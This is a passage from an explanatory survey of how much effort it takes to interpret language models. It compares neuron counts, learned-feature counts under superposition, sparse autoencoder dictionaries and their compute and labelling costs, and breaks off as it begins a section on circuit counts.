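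A neuron's weaker activations are harder to interpret than its strongest ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as the features', but the neurons' interpretability scores fell noticeably when the sample included weaker activations. Neurons also missed some narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none.

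Weak activations matter little for many purposes. For each token, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert MLPs, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But a full explanation of the model would also have to account for that increase.

### Circuits made of neurons

Most researchers who trace circuits had stopped using neurons because the circuits seemed to need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly because earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb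 form in phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state.

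At Transluce's rate of 4.6 cents per neuron, descriptions of all 257 neurons cost about $12. Choosing and grouping the neurons took more effort, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a tool that automates much of this work.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour first. They recorded which neurons mattered most on ten million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, linked neurons that often mattered together, and tested the resulting groups on new prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero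 when the predicted probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four neurons that are active on most text, and removing the other 86,006 in the same layers gave a median of 0.053.

Studying the six neurons one at a time would have been misleading. One of them performs most of the group's function on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the others compensate. The researchers had to test all 64 combinations to see this. A group of 20 neurons has more than a million combinations, and an estimate that assumes a fixed amount of work per neuron leaves out the work of testing them.

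The search found thousands of groups, but they explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups, and even then only partially. Some of this shortfall comes from the method, which uses only the last token of each prompt and assigns a neuron to one group at a time. Better methods should raise the figure, but nobody knows by how much.

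### Neuron count and the four tests

Neuron count is easy to measure in advance. The configuration file doesn't give the effort per neuron, but a pilot study can estimate it. Choi and colleagues' expert needed only six hours for 100 neurons. A pilot of that size would probably miss rare meanings and interactions between neurons, so it gives a better estimate for labelling than for full understanding.

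Like parameter count, neuron count stays the same when someone rescales the weights but rises with padding. It also depends on what counts as one unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation, which doubles the count.

Within one family, neuron count predicts the cost of labelling almost by definition. At 4.6 cents per neuron, labelling would cost about $1,700 for GPT-2 small and $116,000 for Mistral Large. It is less clear whether the labels would be equally good. OpenAI's labels got worse as language models grew, while *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports no effect of scale.

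In the Gemma 3 models, the total neuron count overstates the growth in the number of neurons needed for one prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These figures imply that the total neuron count rose about 35-fold. If researchers had to check every pair of the needed neurons, though, the work would grow about 400-fold.

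Neuron count is the worst predictor across architectures because it ignores attention heads. The effort needed to understand each neuron also depends on the model's design, as Cammarata's changes to InceptionV1 suggest. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained so that each neuron has only a few connections, which makes their circuits easier to read but the models less capable. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrase test, neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 matched 20.1% of the phrases, far more than neurons in ordinary models did, perhaps because it has so many more neurons. Judged by neuron count alone, that model would look harder to understand, even though its individual neurons may be easier to explain.

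## Number of learned features: whether a definite count exists

Neuron count depends partly on how engineers design a network, whereas a feature count would depend only on what the network has learned. Two networks with the same features would have the same count even if one spread them over ten times as many neurons. A full explanation could then state what each feature represents and how the network computes it from earlier ones, so its length would grow with the number of features.

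Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, treat features as basic units of computation in this way. They mention that Anthropic researchers extracted about 12 million interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the list was quite likely "orders of magnitude short". The number of features can predict how much work it takes to understand a model only if a complete list exists and researchers can find out how long it is.

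### Two features in one number

Because of superposition, the width of a layer doesn't determine how many features it stores. Elhage and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on synthetic data. Each network had to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct the original.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in one number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the network stores the first minus the second. A stored value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs,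 both appear in 0.25%. Storing only one feature and ignoring the other would cause errors on 5% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues varied how rare and how important the features were. Their networks represented some features with a dimension each, represented others in shared dimensions and did not represent the rest, with abrupt changes between these outcomes. Features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. An opposite pair shares one dimension, and the five features in a pentagon share two. A layer with 768 dimensions could therefore hold 768 features with a dimension each, 1,536 in pairs or 1,920 in pentagons. They warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

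Other arrangements can hold far more. Garg and colleagues, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), prove that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its width, as long as only a few are present at once. They assume that later components recover each feature by taking a fixed weighted sum of the activations, which requires a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of features present together. If later components instead search for the smallest set of features that fits the activations, the required width grows only about in proportion to that number. A layer's capacity therefore also depends on how the rest of the network recovers its features.

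### Computing features takes more room than storing them

A network must also compute new features from old ones. Adler and Shavit study a simplified version of this task, in which every feature is either present or absent. Each output feature is the AND of two input features, so it is present only if both inputs are. With different parameters, the same network computes a different list of ANDs.

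The parameters must encode which list of output features the network computes, so they need a minimum number of bits. Three output features can come in six orders. A million can come in 1,000,000! orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per feature. In general, m output features need at least on the order of m log m bits. This bound holds for any architecture and, up to a constant factor, even when the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share (less than half) of a suitable set of inputs.

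As in the manual argument, an explanation that let a reader reconstruct the list of ANDs would have to contain those 18.5 million bits too. So when a network combines features in arbitrary ways, the number of features sets a minimum length for the explanation.

Adler and Shavit consider networks made of a few square layers, where n neurons per layer come with about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, computing m features requires n² to be at least on the order of m log m, so n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ten times as many neurons per layer therefore gives a hundred times as many parameters but raises the maximum number of features by a factor of somewhat less than a hundred.

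Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit. In the simplest version, each output feature is assigned a random set of neurons. Each of the feature's two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so the set fires fully only when both inputs are present. The sets overlap, which causes some stray activity, but averaging over each set and applying a cut-off removes it.

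They conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model the size of GPT-2 small could record an arbitrary list of about 11 million ANDs. A model the size of Mistral Large could record about 7.8 billion, roughly 700 times as many. It has 990 times as many parameters and 68 times as many neurons, so on this measure parameter count is a much better guide than neuron count.

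These figures are upper limits, and a trained network may be far below its limit. The bound applies to an architecture that could compute every possible list, but a particular list may be regular enough to need much less space. For example, a network that always computes the AND of every pair doesn't have to record which pairs it uses. Adler and Shavit suggest that one could extend the argument to language models by showing that differently shuffled training texts produce different models, but they don't attempt a proof.

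A network can also compute features that it doesn't use. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a reader can recover the AND of any two inputs from some random, untrained networks. With 10,000 input features, there are about 50 million such ANDs, and possibly nothing later in the network depends on any of them. Counting everything recoverable would give an enormous number with little bearing on how the network works. Excluding the unused features requires experiments on the network, and those experiments are much of the work that the count was supposed to predict.

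### What changes when the dictionary grows

The number of latents in an SAE doesn't directly show how many features a model has, because researchers choose that number before training. A larger SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For instance, a latent for apostrophes may split into separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. This is some evidence against a fixed list of features, because SAEs ought to converge on such a list as they grow.

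Some of these narrower latents may match real distinctions in the model, but latents can also split where no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues summarize work by Makelov and colleagues that used data with exactly two underlying features. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity in the latents. On this combined objective, a dictionary of 1,000 latents built at random did better than the best possible dictionary of two latents.

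Feature absorption is a different problem. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both features are present on "short", so two latents should fire. But if the "short" latent also includes the direction for S, the S latent can stay off, which lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. One latent tracked words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". When they switched off a latent specific to "short", the model's preference for the right first letter fell sharply, while switching off any other latent had little effect. Across the SAEs they tested, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size. Absorption makes each latent harder to describe without changing the number of latents. The description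 of the S latent becomes "starts with S, except for 'short'", and each additional absorbed word adds another exception.

Small dictionaries have the opposite flaw of merging features that often occur together. An intermediate size might still be ideal, or larger SAEs might contain everything in smaller ones plus more detail. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

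The first experiment moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, while others added new information. Adding all the latents with new information reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error by about 10%, so its original set of latents had been incomplete.

They then tested whether the larger SAE's latents were indivisible by training a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE. The second dictionary had only 2,304 entries, yet combinations of about four entries accounted for 55% of the variation among those directions. Many latents therefore seem to be compounds, much as a latent for red cars would combine "red" and "car". The activity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active compound latent than for two simple ones.

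Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis with the second SAE covered only the directions of latents, not how the model uses them, so some compounds might still function as single units in the model. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for better units or choosing the SAE size that suits the task. In the second case, the number of latents reflects the researchers' purpose as well as the model.

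Knowing the right number wouldn't guarantee finding the right features, either. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. In one setting, two common SAE designs reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation in the data but closely matched only three of the directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions. In a real model, the true directions are unknown, so nobody can check which design found them.

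### One curve, many latents

Some features don't correspond to a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model tracks its position in a line of text. SAE training produced ten latents for this position, each active over a different range of character counts. Together they approximate a single curve in activation space, which the model's activations move along as the line gets longer. One could reasonably count this as one feature or as ten.

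In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how badly such curves could distort a count. They model SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features to minimize the total loss, the sum of p_i × L_i(n_i). Here p_i is the fraction of inputs in which feature i appears, n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature, meaning its reconstruction error plus the penalty for activity.

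An ordinary feature is either present or absent. The first SAE latent that represents it removes most of the loss, and a second adds nothing. If every feature were like this, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common features, one per latent.

A circular feature can use many more latents. Each covers an arc of the circle, and adding latents makes the arcs shorter and the fit slightly better. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

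Suppose a circular feature appears in 10% of inputs, and another latent would reduce the loss on those inputs by 0.001, and so the total loss by 0.0001. Using the latent to learn a new feature that appears in one input in 100,000 would reduce the total loss by at most 0.00001. Training therefore assigns the latent to the circle, and the rare feature isn't learned.

To study scaling, Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, extra latents on a common feature soon stop being worth adding, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so using ten times as many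 latents yields only five times as many features.

A single curved feature is enough to cause this. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features because about 97 million latents represented the curved one. Counting latents would overstate the number of features found by a factor of about 33.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points spread over hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05. Estimates of α based on how fast language models improve with size range from 0.07 to 0.34, which would put SAEs in the bad case. The researchers also estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in published SAEs. But the slopes they measured, between −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1+α) in their formula, so α would be negative and those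 SAEs would be in the harmless case.

The best evidence against severe inflation of the count comes from features that vary in strength, as real ones probably do. When the points lay at different distances from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B also had few latents pointing in nearly the same direction, whereas crowding on a curve should produce many. But Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues found SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B spreading curved features over many more latents than the curves have dimensions. Some inflation therefore seems real, but nobody has shown that it approaches the level in the simulation.

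### The part that SAEs leave out

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. Engels and colleagues measured this remainder in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of different sizes. Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for the unexplained share of the variation:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^−0.317

The formula gives 31% with 16,384 latents, 22% with a million, and more than 18.6% with any number. The 18.6% limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes Engels and colleagues tested, so a different method might get below it.

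Engels and colleagues propose that the remainder contains rare features, which larger dictionaries should eventually find, as well as errors introduced by the SAE and a dense component. The dense component is activity spread across too many directions at once for a few latents to describe. A linear function of the original activation could predict part of the remainder, though how much varied widely between SAEs. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The remainder is therefore at least partly systematic, but that doesn't show that it consists of countable features.

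SAE reconstruction error also affects what models do. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents and included the error as an extra component. Removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. If some of that error is dense, a complete list of features might still not fully explain the network.

### Attempts at a direct count

The most promising count so far comes from splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed a new version of the parameter decomposition that Sharkey had described. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, and try to make only a few necessary for any given input. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

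Their main run allowed 38,912 subcomponents. When they halved, doubled or quadrupled this allowance, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. With transcoders, the number of latents in use rose with dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this stability to a strict requirement that the network give nearly the same output whichever unneeded subcomponents are removed. An SAE latent for "short" can include the direction for S without affecting the output on "sun", because the latent is inactive there. A subcomponent that mixed the two could affect the output on "sun" if it were kept, so training discourages such mixtures.

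The result makes it more plausible that a network has a definite number of parts. But subcomponents are pieces of weight matrices, and one mechanism may need several of them, so their number isn't a feature count. The requirement was also only partly met. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents to remove, they still found some that changed the output drastically. The model had about 4,000 non-embedding parameters for each subcomponent in use, but a ratio from one small model is a poor basis for predicting the number of subcomponents in a large one.

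Training data may also limit the number of learned features. In the theoretical model in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026), the feature ranked j appears in a fraction j^−(1+α) of examples, and a network can't learn features that never appear. A dataset of D examples is likely to contain only the features ranked up to roughly D^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, a thousand times as much data contains only about a hundred times as many features.

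This would give a ceiling on the number of features in real models if anyone knew α. For a trillion examples, an α of 0.7 gives about 11 million features and an α of 0.07 gives about 160 billion. Both values of α are within the range Michaud and colleagues discuss.

### Feature count as a planning tool

Researchers can't look up a model's feature count, and a small pilot doesn't solve the problem as it does for neurons, whose total number is known. A hundred latents are a sample from a dictionary whose size the researcher chose, and a larger dictionary might split or recombine them.

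A feature count holds up better when someone rewrites the network, because adding dead neurons or rescaling weights shouldn't change how many features the network uses. It could also make different architectures comparable, since features needn't correspond to neurons or attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues' method works on attention layers as well as MLPs, and they used it to find subcomponents spread across several heads.

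Nobody has yet shown that models with more features take more effort to understand, because nobody has true feature counts for a family of language models. Adler and Shavit's bound links the maximum number of features to parameter count, so until a direct measurement works on larger models, an estimate of that maximum adds little to the parameter count. The number of latents in a particular SAE is still useful for estimating how much work it will take to label that SAE.

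## What it costs to extract and label features

Researchers don't know how many features a model has, but they can calculate the cost of a dictionary of any size. That cost covers the computation to train the SAE and the work of finding out what its latents mean.

### Training one SAE

An SAE multiplies an activation, a list of d numbers, by an encoder matrix to get a value for each of its F latents. It sets most of those values to zero and multiplies the rest by a decoder matrix to rebuild the activation. Each matrix has d × F entries, so the SAE has about 2dF weights.

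Applying a weight to one activation takes a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations. Training on T activations therefore takes about 6 × 2dF × T operations:

training cost = 12dFT

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. Their largest SAE had 128,000 latents and about 1.05 billion weights, nearly five times as many as the layer. By the formula, training it on 1.28 billion activations took about 8 × 10^18 operations. One such SAE for each of the model's 32 layers would have 34 billion weights in total, compared with 8 billion in the model.

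Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reduced the computation by writing code that does most of the arithmetic only for the few latents active on each token. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to find out which ones are active. That takes 2dF operations per activation, so training can take as little as a sixth of the original computation. The number of operations still grows with d, F and T in the same way.

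Training an SAE also requires running the model to produce activations. Running Llama-3.1 8B as far as its middle layer takes roughly 7 billion operations per token. Training a 16,000-latent SAE on those activations takes only 0.8 billion per token, so most of the computation goes into running the model. Training a 128,000-latent SAE takes 6.3 billion, and training a much larger one takes more computation than running the model.

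### How the bill grows with the dictionary

Koriagin and colleagues wanted to know how many different activations an SAE needs, because storing them is expensive. Each Llama activation takes up 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them fill about 9.5 TiB. The researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of unique activations, repeating the stored ones to make up the difference. Quality rose quickly as they added unique activations and then levelled off. These are the results at their largest training budget:

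| Latents | Unique activations needed | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 72.0% |

The lower end of each range is the smallest tested number whose result was within half a percentage point of the best, and the upper end is the next number tested. The number of unique activations required grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, at 1,250 or more per latent. Each doubling of the dictionary explained less additional variation than the one before.

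If total training T has to grow in proportion to the dictionary size F, then 12dFT grows as F². A dictionary ten times larger would take 100 times as much compute to train.

This is an assumption, because Koriagin and colleagues held total training fixed when they measured how many unique activations an SAE needs. They also ran each experiment once, mostly on a single layer. Their results do suggest that larger dictionaries need more training. Doubling total training from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations improved the 128,000-latent SAE by 0.9 percentage points and the 16,000-latent SAE by only 0.1.

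Gao and colleagues measured the total directly and found slower growth. The number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew as about F^0.6 for GPT-2 small and F^0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, training compute grows as F^1.65, so a dictionary ten times larger needs about 45 times as much. But they expected this trend to break down eventually, because otherwise the amount of training per latent would shrink towards zero. F² may therefore overestimate the compute needed for the dictionary sizes tested so far but be more accurate for much larger ones.

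Repeating stored activations saves a lot of storage but less computation, because the SAE still has to process every repetition. By the estimates above, it would cut total computation by a factor of almost nine for Koriagin and colleagues' smallest dictionary and less than two for their largest.

### The GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic tried the method on models in public use. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion activations from one layer of GPT-4. They didn't have enough computing power to train it until it stopped improving.

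Researchers tested how much the SAE had missed by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while GPT-4 ran. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer is so destructive that even a crude reconstruction scores well.

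Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. About 65% of those latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The other 12 million or so are the features Adler and Shavit cite. The largest SAE explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

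Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports finding sparse autoencoder latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The researchers thought that extracting all the features from every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

Dead latents increase the compute needed for each usable latent. In Anthropic's dictionary, 65% of latents were dead, so Anthropic trained almost three for each one it could use. Gao and colleagues initialized the weights differently and added a training signal for inactive latents, and only 7% of theirs died. Their dictionary was half as large as Anthropic's but had about 15 million live latents.

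### More layers instead of wider dictionaries

Each company had studied a single layer, while Google's later public releases covered whole models. For Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B. It stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and trained hundreds of billions of SAE weights.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covered five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, more than 10,000 times as much as the full set of Llama activations above. Its dictionaries have more than a trillion parameters in total, compared with about 44 billion for the five models. At six operations per weight, training on each billion activations would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, or fewer if the engineers skipped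 multiplications by zero.

Much of that total comes from covering the same activations several times. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at three places in every layer, along with transcoders, in several sizes and with different limits on how many latents can be active. The standard sizes are 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with a million at four selected layers of each model. The widest has about a thirtieth as many latents as Anthropic's largest dictionary.

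Some features seem to be spread over several layers, so the team also trained dictionaries that cover many layers at once. A latent that starts in one layer can contribute to that layer and every later one, so a 12-layer model has 78 pairs of layers to connect instead of 12 separate layers. Without shortcuts, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Skipping the zeros made that growth roughly linear, but the number of weights still grows with the square. The team trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer, only for the two smallest models.

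Modest projects need much less compute. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports about 30 hours on one workstation graphics card for its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, including SAE training. But the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the compute required as a major barrier that can restrict SAEs to some layers or models.

### The price of a label

Once researchers have a dictionary, they still need to find out what each latent responds to. Choi and colleagues' expert took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person would need about 360 working years to describe 12 million latents. Language models write nearly all the labels.

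In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues showed 40 short passages that activated a latent to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it what the passages had in common. They estimated that labeling a million latents would cost $200, or 0.02 cents each.

Checking the labels takes far more work than writing them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is labeled "the word 'stop'" but fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". To catch a label that is too broad, a checker has to read passages where the latent doesn't fire as well as passages where it does. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents tend to be rarer and more specific.

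Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of checking labels. In detection, a language model reads a label and a passage and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires. Embedding uses a small model to measure how similar the label and the passage are in meaning. Simulation is the method OpenAI used to score its neuron descriptions. The costs below assume 100 passages per latent and, except for embedding, that Llama 70B does the checking. The last column shows how closely the scores followed human ratings, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

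| Check | Cost per million latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $500 | 0.32 |
| Detection | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $36,000–187,000 | 0.60 |

A label checked by both detection and fuzzing therefore costs about 1.3 cents, more than 60 times as much as an unchecked one. For Anthropic's 12 million live latents, that comes to roughly $154,000, compared with $2,400 for the labels alone.

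A newer figure is higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50, including $45 on checking, to apply Paulo and colleagues' method to 540 latents from Llama 3.2 1B. At 9.3 cents per latent, the Anthropic dictionary would cost about $1.1 million. The price depends heavily on which model does the work and how many passages it reads.

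Latents can also be labelled without a language model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labelled each latent with the five tokens that activated it most strongly. A single pass through 83.5 million tokens was enough to label 99% of a 131,072-latent dictionary for GPT-OSS-20B. But a list of five tokens gives little detail. It can't distinguish "don't stop" from "stop", and nobody has checked the labels against other text.

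None of these prices includes finding out how a latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. To describe such a latent, researchers have to change its activation and study what the model writes, which takes more model runs.

### Why rare features dominate the bill

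Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts get their own latent. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

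With 12 million live latents, the threshold is therefore a little below one appearance in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as Anthropic had. If training compute grows as F², it would increase about 6,900-fold. Even with Gao and colleagues' exponent of 1.65, it would increase about 1,500-fold.

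The same arithmetic applies to any large dictionary. If cost grows as F², an SAE half as wide could find the more common half of the features for a quarter of the cost, with the rarer half accounting for the rest.

Rare features add little to the usual measures of quality. Templeton and colleagues suggest that feature frequencies may follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common feature appears 1/n times as often as the most common one. If a model had a billion features that followed this law, the 12 million most common would account for 79% of all appearances. The remaining 988 million would account for 21% but take up almost the entire training budget.

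Training repeatedly on the same stored activations won't produce a latent for a feature that never appears in them. If a feature appears once in a billion tokens, a random collection of 320 million activations has a 73% chance of missing it.

Rare latents also take more compute to label. Collecting 40 examples of a latent that activates once in a billion tokens means running the model on about 40 billion tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B, this would take around 6 × 10^20 operations, some 80 times as many as training the 128,000-latent SAE. One pass can supply examples for every latent in the dictionary, but only the rare ones require so much text.

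A rare latent can be hard to tell from a dead one. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. The number of latents that appear dead also depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

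Researchers may not need a separate latent for every rare concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City. An explanation could then describe the city as a combination of the two, as long as the model also treats it that way.

Someone interested in a particular subject can also make it common in the training data by choosing text that covers it. Sharkey and colleagues mention that SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations have them. This is an easy solution for a known subject, but it doesn't help anyone find features they haven't thought of.

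### Does the cost grow faster than the model?

Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the cost of SAEs grows faster or slower than the models they explain. At the time, nobody had publicly applied SAEs to every set of activations in a model. The formula shows which further facts would answer the question.

Transformers usually get deeper as they get wider. If depth grows in proportion to the activation width d, the parameter count N grows as d³. The cost of the SAEs then depends on how many layers researchers cover, how many latents they use in each layer and how long they train:

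| Layers covered | Latents per layer grow as | Training activations | Total cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | d | Fixed | N^0.67 |
| All | d | Fixed | N |
| All | d | In step with latents | N^1.33 |
| All | d² | In step with latents | N² |

As models grow, the cost per parameter thus falls for studying one layer but stays the same or rises for studying all of them. The last row corresponds to Adler and Shavit's estimate that the number of features a network can compute grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters. It is the only row where the cost grows faster than the cost of training, if training costs rise as N^1.6, as Filan estimated.

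Nobody knows which row describes real models. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, so a fixed dictionary size isn't enough. The error also fell more slowly as dictionary size grew in the larger models, which makes the rows that require less work less likely to apply if quality is kept constant.

### Dictionary size as a predictor

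Anyone can work out how much compute a dictionary of a given size needs before training it, because the activation width is in the model's configuration file. The size needed for a given quality is harder to predict, though small experiments help. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to their three smaller dictionaries and used it to predict the results for the one with 128,000 latents. The prediction was good at the largest training budget but less accurate at smaller ones. However, a formula for reconstruction quality can't be used to tell when the list of features is complete.

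The cost changes little when someone rewrites the model. Dead neurons add nothing to the residual stream, so they don't affect the cost of training an SAE there. Rescaling the activations shouldn't matter either, since researchers normally bring them to a standard size before training. Extra residual-stream entries that are always zero would raise d and therefore the calculated cost, but a researcher could easily find and remove them.

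Within one model family, the evidence suggests that extracting and labeling features takes more effort for larger models. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, a 32,000-latent SAE explained 79.6% of the variation in a layer of Qwen3-1.7B but only 74.3% in Qwen3-8B, so the larger model would need a larger dictionary to match. This effort doesn't include the hours needed to work out how the latents combine.

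The training formula carries over to new architectures more easily than a figure for hours per neuron, because it depends on the width of the activations and not on what produced them. An SAE for a mixture-of-experts model therefore costs the same as one for an ordinary model of equal width. The number of unique activations needed also seems to depend little on the type of SAE. Three common designs with 32,000 latents all levelled off at about 40 million. Spending the same amount may still leave more unexplained in a model that relies heavily on features spread across attention heads or layers, because SAEs are hard to apply to such features.

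## Circuit count

Unlike labels alone, circuits show how a network's parts work together, so a full explanation of a network might consist of all its circuits. The cost of understanding the network would then be roughly the number of circuits times the cost of explaining one.

"Circuit count" can refer to several quantities. Some researchers report the size of one circuit, measured by the number of components or connections in it. The term can also mean the number of circuits in a network, or the number of connections between features across the whole network, regardless of behaviour.

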